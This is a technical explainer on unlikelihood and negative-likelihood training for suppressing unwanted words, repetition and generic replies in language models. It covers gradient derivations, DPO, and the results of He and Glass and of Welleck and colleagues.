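# Unlikelihood and negative-example training for suppressing unwanted words and phrases in language models

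## How training lowers the probability of a token

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To write, it produces a token, appends it to the text so far and predicts again. Developers train the model mainly on human text, by raising the probability of each token that comes next in that text. This works well for making a model write as people do, but poorly for removing something in particular, such as an insult, a sentence repeated for a whole page, or a stock phrase that turns up in every story.

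In negative-example training, the developer supplies text that the model should not produce and trains the model with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) that falls as this text becomes less probable. Developers can also delete offending documents from the training data or block words while the model writes. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) argue in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* that filtering also removes the acceptable text around each bad passage, and that rules at generation time make every later request slower or more complicated. The best-known form of negative-example training is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetitive output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Negative Learning in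 Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the same principle is now used in preference training and in "machine unlearning", the removal of private or harmful material from a finished model. All these forms of negative-example training act on the model's probabilities for the next token, and a few lines of calculus are enough to derive their effect.

### Logits, likelihood and decoding

At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If a_i is the logit of token i, then

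p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Every method for suppressing text therefore makes some other text more likely, whether or not anyone chose that text.

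Likelihood training, the standard method, minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) gives the derivative of this loss with respect to each token's logit, which is p_i − 1 for the actual next token and p_i for every other token, where p_i is the model's probability for token i. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct token's logit up by 1 − p_i and every other logit down by p_i, all scaled by a small learning rate. So ordinary training already lowers the probability of an unwanted token wherever the human text continues differently, but it treats that token like any other wrong answer.

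Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model fits real text. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text that the model did not see in training, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. But perplexity measures predictions on human text, and Welleck and colleagues observed that two models with the same perplexity can generate very different text.

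A decoding rule turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token and retains the highest-scoring results. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually from only the more probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

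The decoding rule affects how well a penalty appears to work. If an unwanted token has probability 0.60 and the next most likely token has 0.25, greedy decoding always emits the unwanted token, and plain sampling emits it 60% of the time. Training that changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35 cuts the sampled rate by a quarter but doesn't change the greedy choice. Once a token falls below a top-k or nucleus cutoff, lowering its probability further has no visible effect at that position.

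### Two penalties and their gradients

A negative candidate is a token that the loss is meant to make less probable at a given position. Write p for its probability. The literature uses two main penalties:

- the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p)
- negative likelihood, log p

Negative likelihood is likelihood training with its sign reversed, which is why many papers call it gradient ascent. Training normally adds either penalty to a likelihood term, so the total loss at a position is −log p(correct token) + α × penalty. The weight α sets the penalty's strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary likelihood training. If a position has several negative candidates, the penalty is summed over them.

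Papers use the names of these penalties inconsistently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls one of its baselines "unlikelihood", but the baseline's formula minimises log p on unwanted replies. That is negative likelihood, which behaves in nearly the opposite way to unlikelihood.

To see this, take the softmax formula and ask how p responds to each logit. It changes with the candidate's own logit at the rate p(1 − p), and with the logit of any other token j at the rate −p·p_j. Multiplying these rates by the derivative of each loss in p, and reversing the sign because training goes downhill, gives the pushes:

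| Penalty | Derivative in p | Push on the unwanted logit | Push on another token j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood, log p | 1/p | −(1 − p) | +p_j |
| Unlikelihood, −log(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p) | −p | +p_j·p/(1 − p) |

In each row the pushes on all tokens add up to zero.

Under negative likelihood, the downward push on a token grows as its probability falls. A token at 0.60 gets a push of 0.40, and a token at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Log p also has no lower limit (it is about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and about −9.2 at 0.0001), so training can keep reducing the total loss by making an already negligible token even less likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the negative-likelihood term can therefore outweigh the likelihood terms on acceptable text, which cannot go below zero. Rafailov and colleagues left their negative-likelihood baseline out of their summarization and dialogue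 comparisons because it produced generally meaningless responses, which they attributed to unconstrained likelihood minimization.

Unlikelihood training reverses this pattern. The gradient on the unwanted token's logit equals the token's probability, p, so it is large while the token is likely and shrinks as the token becomes rare. When p is 0.01, the gradient is only 0.01. The loss cannot fall below zero, and training on the token nearly stops as the loss approaches that limit. The weakness is that the gradient is also small for a token that is already fairly rare but still more common than the developer wants.

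For a single negative candidate with probability p, the push on any other token's logit never exceeds p, so it stays below 1 (or below α once the mixing weight is applied). The factor p/(1 − p) in the last cell of the table grows without limit as p nears 1, and so does the loss, but the factor multiplies p_j, which cannot exceed 1 − p because the two tokens share one distribution. When the unwanted token has probability 0.99, the factor is 99, but all the other tokens together have only 0.01, so the largest possible gain for any of them is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. The factor's growth has caused some confusion. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate the same factor of 99 and warn that the updates to all other logits then grow about a hundredfold. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding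 Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, write that the gradient for the correct token "explodes".

Mu and colleagues set α to 0.0001 because of their argument. With that weight, the model solved 35.4% of problems on one mathematics competition test, compared with 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005, the other two weights they tried. These results support a small weight in their setting, but they aren't evidence of the explosion. A small weight probably worked best because they penalised every token of long wrong solutions that the model found highly probable. The penalty then applies a push close to 1 to each confident token, while the likelihood loss applies almost no push to confidently correct tokens and so does little to offset the penalty.

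Neither penalty specifies where the freed probability should go. Both raise each remaining token's logit by an amount proportional to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains on the others with every step. This contributes to what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Deleting the unwanted token and rescaling the rest would instead preserve the ratios between the remaining tokens.

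### A four-token example

Take a vocabulary of four tokens. The unwanted one has probability 0.60, the correct one 0.25, and two irrelevant ones have 0.10 and 0.05. For the unlikelihood loss, p/(1 − p) is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. With α = 1 the pushes on the logits are:

| Token | Probability | From likelihood | From unlikelihood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.2 |
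| Correct | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.375 | +1.125 |
| Irrelevant | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.025 |

The penalty doubles the decrease in the unwanted token's logit, makes the increase in the correct token's logit 50% larger, and turns a small decrease for the two irrelevant tokens into a small increase. With a learning rate of 0.1, applied directly to the logits, the probabilities move to about 0.553 for the unwanted token, 0.291 for the correct one, and 0.104 and 0.052 for the irrelevant ones. With a learning rate of 1, the correct token's logit would rise so far that both irrelevant tokens would lose probability, even though their own logits had risen.

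Suppose training has lowered the unwanted token's probability to 0.20 and the other tokens have kept their proportions, with the correct token at 0.50 and the two irrelevant ones at 0.20 and 0.10. The factor p/(1 − p) is now 0.25, and the combined pushes on the logits are −0.4 for the unwanted token, +0.625 for the correct one, and −0.15 and −0.075 for the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant logits now fall, as they would under likelihood training, but less steeply.

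The gradient on an irrelevant token's logit changes sign at a threshold that depends on p, the probability of the unwanted token. An irrelevant token j gets −p_j from the likelihood term and +α·p_j·p/(1 − p) from the penalty, and the two cancel when p = 1/(1 + α). This threshold is 0.5 for α = 1, the value that Welleck and colleagues give, and two thirds for α = 0.5. Above it, the loss raises the logits of all tokens except the unwanted one, including tokens that make no sense in the context. Below it, the loss behaves like likelihood training with extra weight on one mistake. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) shows that a loss contrasting just two tokens avoids this side effect, because its gradient is zero for irrelevant logits.

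Lin and colleagues see the threshold as a more serious fault. They argue that above it, the size of the gradient on the correct token exceeds 1, so training would have to lower that token's probability to shrink the gradient. This is wrong because training follows the direction of the gradient and does not minimise its size. The push on the correct logit is positive on both sides of the threshold and larger above it, as the +1.125 in the table shows.

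In the same example, again with α = 1, negative likelihood gives combined pushes of −1 for the unwanted token, +1 for the correct one and zero for the other two. These values are the same at a probability of 0.60, 0.20 or any other. Leaving the irrelevant tokens' logits unchanged is an apparent advantage over unlikelihood, but the unwanted and correct logits keep moving apart at the same rate long after the unwanted token has stopped appearing.

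When there are several negative candidates, training can raise the logit of a token it is meant to suppress. Welleck and colleagues penalise every earlier token of the passage except the one that comes next. If one candidate has probability 0.90 and another 0.05, the penalty on the weaker candidate pushes its logit down by 0.05, but the penalty on the stronger one pushes that same logit up by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The likelihood term lowers it by another 0.05, leaving a net rise of 0.35. The weaker candidate's logit starts to fall only after the stronger candidate's probability has dropped.

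The formulas above treat logits as if training could set each one independently. In a real network, logits depend on millions or billions of shared weights, so an update that lowers a word's probability in one context also shifts predictions in others. Any resulting unintended change in the probability of acceptable text is a collateral change. The formulas give the gradient only at the penalized position, so experiments are needed to measure how far the effect spreads.

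### Training text and the model's own output

A developer can apply the same penalty in two places. In the token-level version of Welleck and colleagues, the model trains on human text, and at each position the loss raises the probability of the token that follows and lowers the probability of the negative candidates. The text always supplies the correct token, so the likelihood term and the penalty act together, as in the example above.

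In Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level version, the model reads the opening of a passage and writes the continuation itself, and training penalizes tokens in that continuation. A model that is generating text builds on its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. Human text contains few such contexts, so a penalty on human text may never cover the ones where the unwanted output arises. Because writing continuations is slow, they used this version only for a short final stage of training, with openings of 50 tokens and continuations of 100.

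Penalties on the model's own output also fall on tokens where unlikelihood has the most effect. Most negative candidates in human text have a tiny probability at any given position, so a push of p barely changes them. A token that the model has just chosen by greedy decoding was the most probable one at its position. However, nobody has supplied a correct token for that position. If the four-token distribution came up in the model's own continuation, the penalty alone would push the unwanted token by −0.60 and the three alternatives by +0.375, +0.15 and +0.075. The more probable alternatives get larger pushes, whether or not they are better choices. Developers usually mix in ordinary likelihood updates on other text to keep the model stable.

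The effect of training also depends on how precisely the developer marks the unwanted tokens. Mu and colleagues had a model attempt mathematics problems, kept 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model assigned especially high probability, and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token in them. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps and much ordinary grammar, so penalizing the whole solution makes these less probable along with the error.

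### Direct Preference Optimization

Penalties on whole replies are now most familiar from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Each training item is a preference pair: a prompt with two replies, y⁺, which a judge preferred, and y⁻, which the judge rejected. The loss is

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β a constant, 0.1 by default in their experiments. The loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens relative to the original model. Its gradient splits, as Wang and colleagues set out, into a likelihood term on y⁺ and a negative-likelihood term on y⁻, with the same positive weight w on both. Since log π(y⁻) is the sum of log p over the tokens of the rejected reply, that term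 pushes each of those tokens down by w(1 − p) and lifts every rival by w·p_j. This is the direction of negative likelihood, and again the push is hardest on tokens that are already rare. Where the two replies begin with the same words, the terms cancel. At the first token where they differ, the rejected token's logit gets −w, the preferred token's gets +w, and all others get zero, just as in the example with negative likelihood. From there on the contexts differ, and nothing at those positions offsets the push on the rejected reply. What DPO adds to plain negative likelihood is the weight, w = β·σ(−β × gap), which shrinks as the gap grows: with β = 0.1 it is 0.05 at the start and about 0.012 once the gap in log-probability has widened by 20. The brake responds only to the gap, however, and the loss leaves open where the probability goes, as Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*,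 emphasise, so that both replies can become less probable while the loss improves.

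## Malicious and stock replies in dialogue models

Penalties on whole replies predate DPO. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used them to stop chatbots from giving hostile replies and from answering "I don't know" to almost everything. Their work slightly preceded unlikelihood training, and Welleck and colleagues group the two with other methods that raise a model's scores for true examples and lower them for negative ones. However, He and Glass's loss is negative likelihood, so the push on a token does not weaken as the token becomes less likely.

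He and Glass trained a separate model on each of three collections of conversation: technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, transcribed telephone calls (Switchboard) and film dialogue (OpenSubtitles). Each model was a small recurrent network with one hidden layer of 600 units.

### From expected risk to negative updates

He and Glass start from a criterion c(x, y), which equals 1 if y is a bad reply to the input x and 0 otherwise. The expected risk is the probability that the model gives a bad reply. For one input it is

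risk = Σ_y P(y|x) · c(x, y)

where P(y|x) is the model's probability for the reply. Training changes P but not c, and the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P. Therefore

∇risk = Σ_y P(y|x) · c(x, y) · ∇log P(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the model. A developer can estimate it by sampling replies, ignoring the acceptable ones and taking a step that lowers log P for each bad one.

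The factor P(y|x) weights each bad reply by how often the model gives it. An insult with a one-in-a-million chance contributes almost nothing and would almost never appear in samples. For hostile replies, He and Glass therefore wrote the sentences in advance and applied the full step on log P to each, which is negative likelihood without the factor P(y|x). Log P has no lower limit, so a stopping rule replaces the missing factor by ending the updates on a sentence once its probability drops below a set level.

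Each negative update alternates with a positive one, an ordinary likelihood step on a pair from the training data. The positive update had a weight of 0.1 for the hostile replies on Ubuntu and 1 in the other experiments. Negative updates also change parameters that the model uses in every other conversation, and preliminary trials had shown that it needed the positive updates to keep its original performance. Zhang and colleagues later found that a model trained without any likelihood terms produced purely disfluent text after a few steps. In the hostile-reply experiment, the positive pair comes from an unrelated dialogue, so it protects the model's general ability but does not provide another answer to the input that prompted the insult.

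### Hostile sentences and their rewordings

Tianxing He and James Glass wrote 500 hostile sentences for training and 500 similar ones for testing. For example, the training list includes "i will kill you" and "you are stupid", and the test list includes "i'm going to kill you" and "you are so stupid". They used an automatic search to look for inputs that made the model assign a high probability to each sentence.

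A sentence counts as a hit if the search finds an input for which its words are at least as probable as the average word of a real reply. On Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, every word had to meet this threshold. Very few sentences did so on Switchboard, so He and Glass used the average over the sentence's words there. The Ubuntu model's perplexity of 59.49 gives a threshold of about 1.7% per word. A hit rate of 16.4% means that the search found a qualifying input for 82 of the 500 sentences. It is weak evidence of how often users would see them, because a four-token sentence exactly at the threshold has a probability of only about 8 in 100 million. With greedy decoding, the search could make the model produce very few of the sentences.

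To enlarge the training list, He and Glass had a separate model generate one or four paraphrases of each sentence, for a total of 1,000 or 2,500 targets.

| Collection | Training targets | Hits, training list | Hits, test list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | none | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.49 |
| | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.42 |
| | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 60.72 |
| | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.11 |
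| Switchboard | none | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.81 |
| | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.91 |
| | 1,000 | 2.4% | 5% | 42.96 |
| | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.51 |
| OpenSubtitles | none | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.81 |
| | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.90 |
| | 1,000 | 5.2% | 7% | 68.77 |
| | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.07 |

On Ubuntu, the penalty worked almost as well on sentences outside the training list as on those in it, though perplexity rose 4% with the largest list. It transferred less well on Switchboard, where training on 500 sentences removed most hits on those sentences but only about half of the hits on the test list. Adding paraphrases to the training list closed much of this gap, even though the paraphrase model sometimes changed the meaning, as when it turned "i will kill you" into "i'll kill myself".

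The test sentences are close rewordings, so the results are evidence that the penalty also affects similar phrasings. They don't establish that the model avoids hostility in general.

He and Glass say that perplexity worsened little or not at all. That fits Ubuntu and Switchboard, but on OpenSubtitles perplexity rose by 10% with 500 targets, fell below its starting point with 1,000 and rose again with 2,500. This erratic pattern suggests that the changes came partly from differences between training runs. OpenSubtitles also had the most hits before training, probably because film dialogue contains many hostile lines, which the model keeps learning from the positive updates. Replies to ordinary inputs changed little, since the ten best replies from beam search overlapped by more than 90% before and after training.

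A written list covers only what its writers anticipate. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) replace the list with a reward model, which scores replies, and a second language model, which learns to produce low-scoring ones. Their method, RePULSe, applies negative likelihood to these replies alongside standard reinforcement learning, which trains the main model towards higher scores. In a two-token test with the prompt "This man is a", they measured the total probability of outputs containing listed words, mostly swear words. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it quickly and then stalled because the model rarely sampled such outputs. RePULSe kept lowering it at nearly the same average reward. It also gave a better trade-off between average reward and very bad replies in models of 135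 million and one billion parameters. Each training step takes about twice the computation, and the method leaves the developer with a second model trained to produce harmful text.

### Common words caught in the penalty

Hostile sentences are made mostly of ordinary words. A negative update on "i hate you" lowers the probability of "i", "hate", "you" and the marker that ends the sentence. The next target may well contain "you" too, and the reductions add up. He and Glass found that common words from the target list sometimes received a low probability even in normal test dialogue, especially when the positive updates had a small weight.

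Their remedy, frequent word avoiding, does not apply the negative gradient to seven tokens: "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end marker, so in "i hate you" it penalizes only "hate".

This remedy helped only partly. On OpenSubtitles, almost every word in the hostile test sentences still became less probable, though the effect was stronger without the remedy. He and Glass would have preferred to penalise only the key words, such as "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge". Leaving a word out of the loss does not keep its probability constant, because updates on the neighbouring words still change the shared weights.

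Larger models have the same problem. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, trained a model to forget facts about fictional authors, using a variant of negative likelihood with a lower bound. Its score for general usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They then had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the facts and penalised only those. The score still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting even the unpenalised words. Adding a likelihood term on those words slowed the decline markedly. Preserving common words apparently requires training the model to predict them as well as exempting them from the penalty.

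Newer methods also replace the fixed word list. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) scale the penalty on each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. A predictable "the" gets almost no penalty, while a name gets a large one. This separated the words that carried an answer from the filler better than the earlier weightings they tested. Entropy is still a rough guide because the first word of a reply is often hard to predict, so the "i" in "i hate you" might well get a substantial penalty.

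Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, learn the weights during training instead. Their method penalises a token only to the extent that the penalty does not conflict with good predictions on text the model should retain. He and Glass approximated this by hand when they exempted "you" and "i". The learned weights gave better trade-offs between forgetting and retention than the earlier methods in the comparison.

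### Replies that fit every question

Dialogue models of this period also tended to give safe, empty answers such as "I don't know". Emptiness is hard to test for automatically, so He and Glass targeted frequency instead. Their metric, max-ratio, is the share of test inputs that receive the model's most common reply, word for word. They report a max-ratio of around 0.3 for their baseline models, but their results range from 0.044 on Ubuntu to 0.374 on Switchboard.

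During training, the model answers each input by greedy decoding, and a counter tracks how often each reply appears in the current and previous 200 batches, roughly 13,000 replies. If a reply's share exceeds a threshold, such as 1%, one update lowers that reply's probability and another raises the probability of the human reply to the same input. With equal weights, the two updates together have the form of DPO's gradient, except that they are controlled by the frequency count instead of the gap between the two replies' scores.

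The end marker was again a problem because it appears in every negative example. After repeated penalties, the model produced long, ungrammatical replies, one of which included "a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah". Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, presumably because the marker gained probability whenever the words around it lost some. He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal penalty for the marker.

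The table gives results for the lowest threshold reported on each collection, which is 0.1% for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and 1% for Switchboard. Higher trigram entropy means more variety in three-word sequences.

| Collection | Max-ratio before | Max-ratio after | Max-ratio, human replies | Trigram entropy before / after / human | Perplexity before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.92 / 7.55 / 11.32 | 59.49 / 60.06 |
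| Switchboard | 37.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 2.42 / 6.03 / 9.65 | 42.81 / 44.32 |
| OpenSubtitles | 20% | 0.6% | 0.47% | 4.59 / 8.13 / 10.98 | 70.81 / 75.71 |

After negative training, the most common reply was about as rare as in human conversation, but replies overall were still much less varied than human ones. On Switchboard and OpenSubtitles, a decoding rule that penalizes replies that are likely regardless of the input produced more variety than negative training. However, its most common reply was more frequent, making up 23% of replies on Switchboard and 3.6% on OpenSubtitles. Thresholds that were too low made replies too long or ungrammatical.

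Four people compared 300 pairs of replies for each collection. On Switchboard they preferred the retrained model in 36.4% of pairs and the original in 18.3%, with ties in the rest. He and Glass report a significant win on all three collections, but the OpenSubtitles margin, 22.6% to 19.0%, could be due to chance. The raters also judged each pair separately, so they could not notice a stock answer recurring. Some of the new replies were unrelated to the input. For example, the retrained Switchboard model answered a remark about long-haired cats with "i've been in a very very good shape".

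### Negative distillation

Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, object to penalising replies by frequency, because a generic reply that isn't common goes unpenalised. The count also treats each reply as a whole, so a stock phrase with meaningless words added to the end counts as a new reply. When they retrained a model by He and Glass's method, it answered a customer seeking a refund with "That's fine. Your mind and address number. number."

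Their alternative is to train a "negative teacher", a model that gives a generic reply to any input, on the half of the training data whose replies follow the most varied inputs. The main model then learns from human replies as usual, but with an added unlikelihood loss on every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probability for that token. Further loss terms push the main model's internal activations away from the teacher's. The negative candidates therefore depend on the input, and a generic reply can be penalized the first time it appears.

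One comparison used greedy decoding on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Negative training raised the share of distinct three-word sequences from 0.058 to 0.076, but it also made rare words less common and lowered BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with the human reply, from 0.395 to 0.183. Negative distillation raised the share of distinct sequences to 0.145 and kept BLEU-4 at 0.388. Judges found its replies more fluent than those from negative training in 91.3% of comparisons, but rated the two about even on informativeness.

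Some of that gap may come from the set-up. With beam search and a length penalty, negative training gave shorter replies, its BLEU-4 recovered to 0.334, and it beat the ordinary model on every measure of variety. Li and colleagues list the 1% threshold and equal weighting among their settings for negative training, but not the reduced penalty on the end marker. In He and Glass's trials, a full penalty on that marker had produced the same kind of rambling.

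## Repeated phrases in long passages

He and Glass's frequency counter compares whole replies, so it misses phrases that recur within a single passage, which was the more obvious fault in models that wrote at length. Welleck and colleagues gave a language model 50-word excerpts from Wikipedia and had it continue them by greedy decoding. About 43% of the n-grams (runs of consecutive words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. After one passage about failing engines, the model repeated "We're going to crash" until it reached the length limit.

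The model also tended to repeat words when it was given human text and predicted only the next word. Its top prediction had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Its top predictions also included about 40% fewer distinct words than the human text (11,600 versus 18,900).

### The argument against likelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., ICLR 2020) describes the cause of such degeneration as unknown and lists three existing explanations. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, might favour repetition. Repetition might also be intrinsic to human language, or a model that learns from a fixed body of text might be unable to take account of what people use language for.

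"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" argues that the likelihood objective is the main cause of repetition, for two reasons. First, it optimizes the whole next-token distribution and puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding and beam search depend on the top of the ranking. Second, it trains the model only to predict the next token of human text, so it doesn't correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own text.

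Changing the training objective while keeping the same architecture and data led to much less repetition. This shows that the objective can control repetition. It is weaker evidence that the original objective caused the repetition, because a penalty aimed directly at repeats should reduce them whatever their cause.

### Earlier words and repeated n-grams

The token-level version penalises every earlier word of the passage except the actual next one. It needs no labels because the negative candidates come from the text itself. The penalty is intended to make wrong repeats less likely and to lower the probability of common words, since these appear in almost every preceding context.

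Sequence-level unlikelihood training has the model continue 50-token excerpts for 100 tokens each. A token in the continuation becomes a negative candidate if it belongs to an n-gram that has already occurred. If the model writes "We're going to crash. We're going to crash.", the loss penalises only the words in the second sentence.

Welleck and colleagues tested both versions on a 16-layer Transformer, which they trained for up to 150,000 updates on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They then ran the sequence-level stage for only 1,500 updates. About half of these used the sequence penalty, and the rest used the loss from the first stage.

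### Results with greedy decoding and beam search

The main measure of repetition is the share of 4-grams in a continuation that duplicate another:

repetition = 1 − (number of distinct 4-grams / total number of 4-grams)

A continuation of 100 words contains 97 4-grams, so a score of .442 means that about 43 of them are duplicates. The human score of .006 means less than one duplicate per passage. The table gives repetition and the number of distinct words on the test articles under both decoding rules.

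| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam | Distinct words, greedy | Distinct words, beam | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 10,800 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level | .283 | .336 | 13,200 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | .137 | .019 | 13,100 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both | .058 | .013 | 15,400 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | 19,800 | 19,800 | – |

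Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, from .442 to .013, but the first number comes from the likelihood model under greedy decoding and the second from the combined model under beam search. When both models use the same decoding rule, repetition falls by 87% with greedy decoding (.442 to .058) and by 97.5% with beam search (.523 to .013). The mismatch affects the vocabulary result more, since the reported 77% gain in distinct words becomes 43% with greedy decoding and about 100% with beam search. A later survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), misreports the repetition comparison by giving .442 and .013 as if both came from beam search.

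Sequence-level training accounted for most of the improvement. On its own, it cut repetition in greedy decoding by 69%, and perplexity ended slightly below the baseline. Token-level training cut repetition by 36% and raised perplexity by 5%. Sequence-level training mainly changed what the model did after it had begun to repeat itself, which rarely happens in human text. When the model predicted human text, the share of its top predictions that repeated a recent word fell only from .627 to .609.

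Some of this gain did not depend on identifying repeats. In a control experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words in each continuation. Greedy repetition on the validation articles still fell from .429 to .253, compared with .130 when the penalty targeted repeated n-grams. A random word from a looping continuation has a good chance of belonging to the loop, and lowering the probability of any word the model strongly favours can help it leave the loop. Penalising 90% of the words gave no benefit, as greedy repetition was .434 and the number of distinct words halved.

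Sampling already avoided most of the repetition without any new training. The likelihood model's rate of repeated 4-grams was .0154 when it drew words from the most probable 90% of the distribution (nucleus sampling). Welleck and colleagues object that sampling leaves the model's faulty probabilities in place, and that tasks such as translation usually rely on beam search. Their models also reduced repetition with sampling, but to below the rate in human writing (.0007 for the combined model). The combined model's continuations contained 32,400 distinct words, against 19,800 in the human text. The likelihood model's sampled text was already more varied than human writing, so the penalty moved it further from human usage at this setting.

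### GPT-2 and the human judges

Welleck and colleagues applied the sequence-level stage to the medium version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to test whether it could reduce repetition in an existing model. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from .506 to .042. Perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, which they describe as maintaining the model's quality.

The repetition score of .506 and perplexity of 20.75 are for GPT-2 before any training on Wikitext-103. A fairer comparison is with a copy trained further on the same articles by likelihood alone, which reached a perplexity of 15.82 but still had a repetition score of .460. Further likelihood training therefore barely reduced the repetition, which supports the thesis, but the unlikelihood model's perplexity was 17% higher than the likelihood-trained copy's. Part of this difference may come from the training schedule, since only about half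 of the unlikelihood model's updates were likelihood updates. The unlikelihood model's top predictions were also less varied, covering 11,300 distinct tokens, compared with 11,800 for the likelihood-trained copy and 13,300 for the original GPT-2.

Human judges compared pairs of continuations of the same excerpt and chose the more natural one. Crowdworkers preferred the combined model to the likelihood model, both with beam search, in 41 of 50 comparisons. Token-level training alone won 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. Workers first had to pass two checks in which the right answer was a human continuation and the wrong one came from the greedy likelihood model. The checks removed careless workers, but they may also have selected people who particularly disliked the likelihood model's style.

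Human judges compared the combined model with two decoding fixes that developers already had, nucleus sampling and beam blocking (which stops the model from producing the same 4-gram twice). Crowdworkers favoured the combined model by 47 to 33 over nucleus sampling and by 50 to 34 over beam blocking, but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language-processing researchers, who did not know which model had written what, favoured it by 30 to 6 and 25 to 9, and both results were significant. The claim that unlikelihood training beats the decoding fixes therefore rests on 70 judgments by specialists. Crowdworkers preferred the human text to the combined model's by 46 to 26.

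### Names, function words and other necessary repeats

Ordinary prose needs repetition. An article about an admiral repeats the admiral's name, and every article repeats "the" and "of". *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) criticises token-level unlikelihood and n-gram blocking for penalising repeats whether or not the text needs them.

This is partly unfair to the token-level loss, which exempts the word that actually comes next. If the article continues with the admiral's name, the model learns to produce the name. But if the article continues with "he", the loss treats the name as an error because it appeared earlier, even though it would have been acceptable there too. The same happens to "the" at almost every position where the writer used another word.

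Welleck and colleagues report the share of positions where the model's top prediction repeats a recent word, and the share where it does so wrongly. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of correct repeats. Token-level training lowered wrong repeats from 35.2% to 31.1% of positions and correct repeats from 27.5% to 26.6%. By this rough estimate, the model lost one correct repeat for every four or five wrong ones it avoided. Sequence-level training alone left correct repeats almost unchanged, at 27.4%.

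With nucleus sampling, unlikelihood training suppresses more of the ordinary reuse of words. The likelihood model already repeated recent words slightly less often than people do, at 46.2% of positions compared with 48.7%. Token-level training lowered the rate to 38.1%, and sequence-level training lowered it to 45.0%.

The sequence-level loss is applied to the model's own continuations, which have no actual next word to exempt, so it treats the second mention of a long title as a loop. This does little harm in encyclopedia articles, where people repeat few 4-grams within 100 words. Contracts, recipes and computer code repeat exact phrases far more often, so the same rule would penalise much correct text in them.

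### Repetition as a reward

Both versions of unlikelihood training require the developer to specify which tokens are bad. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) point out that this is hard for a property such as toxicity, where a separate classifier may score a passage without marking the offending words. They propose reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the whole passage, and test it on repetition.

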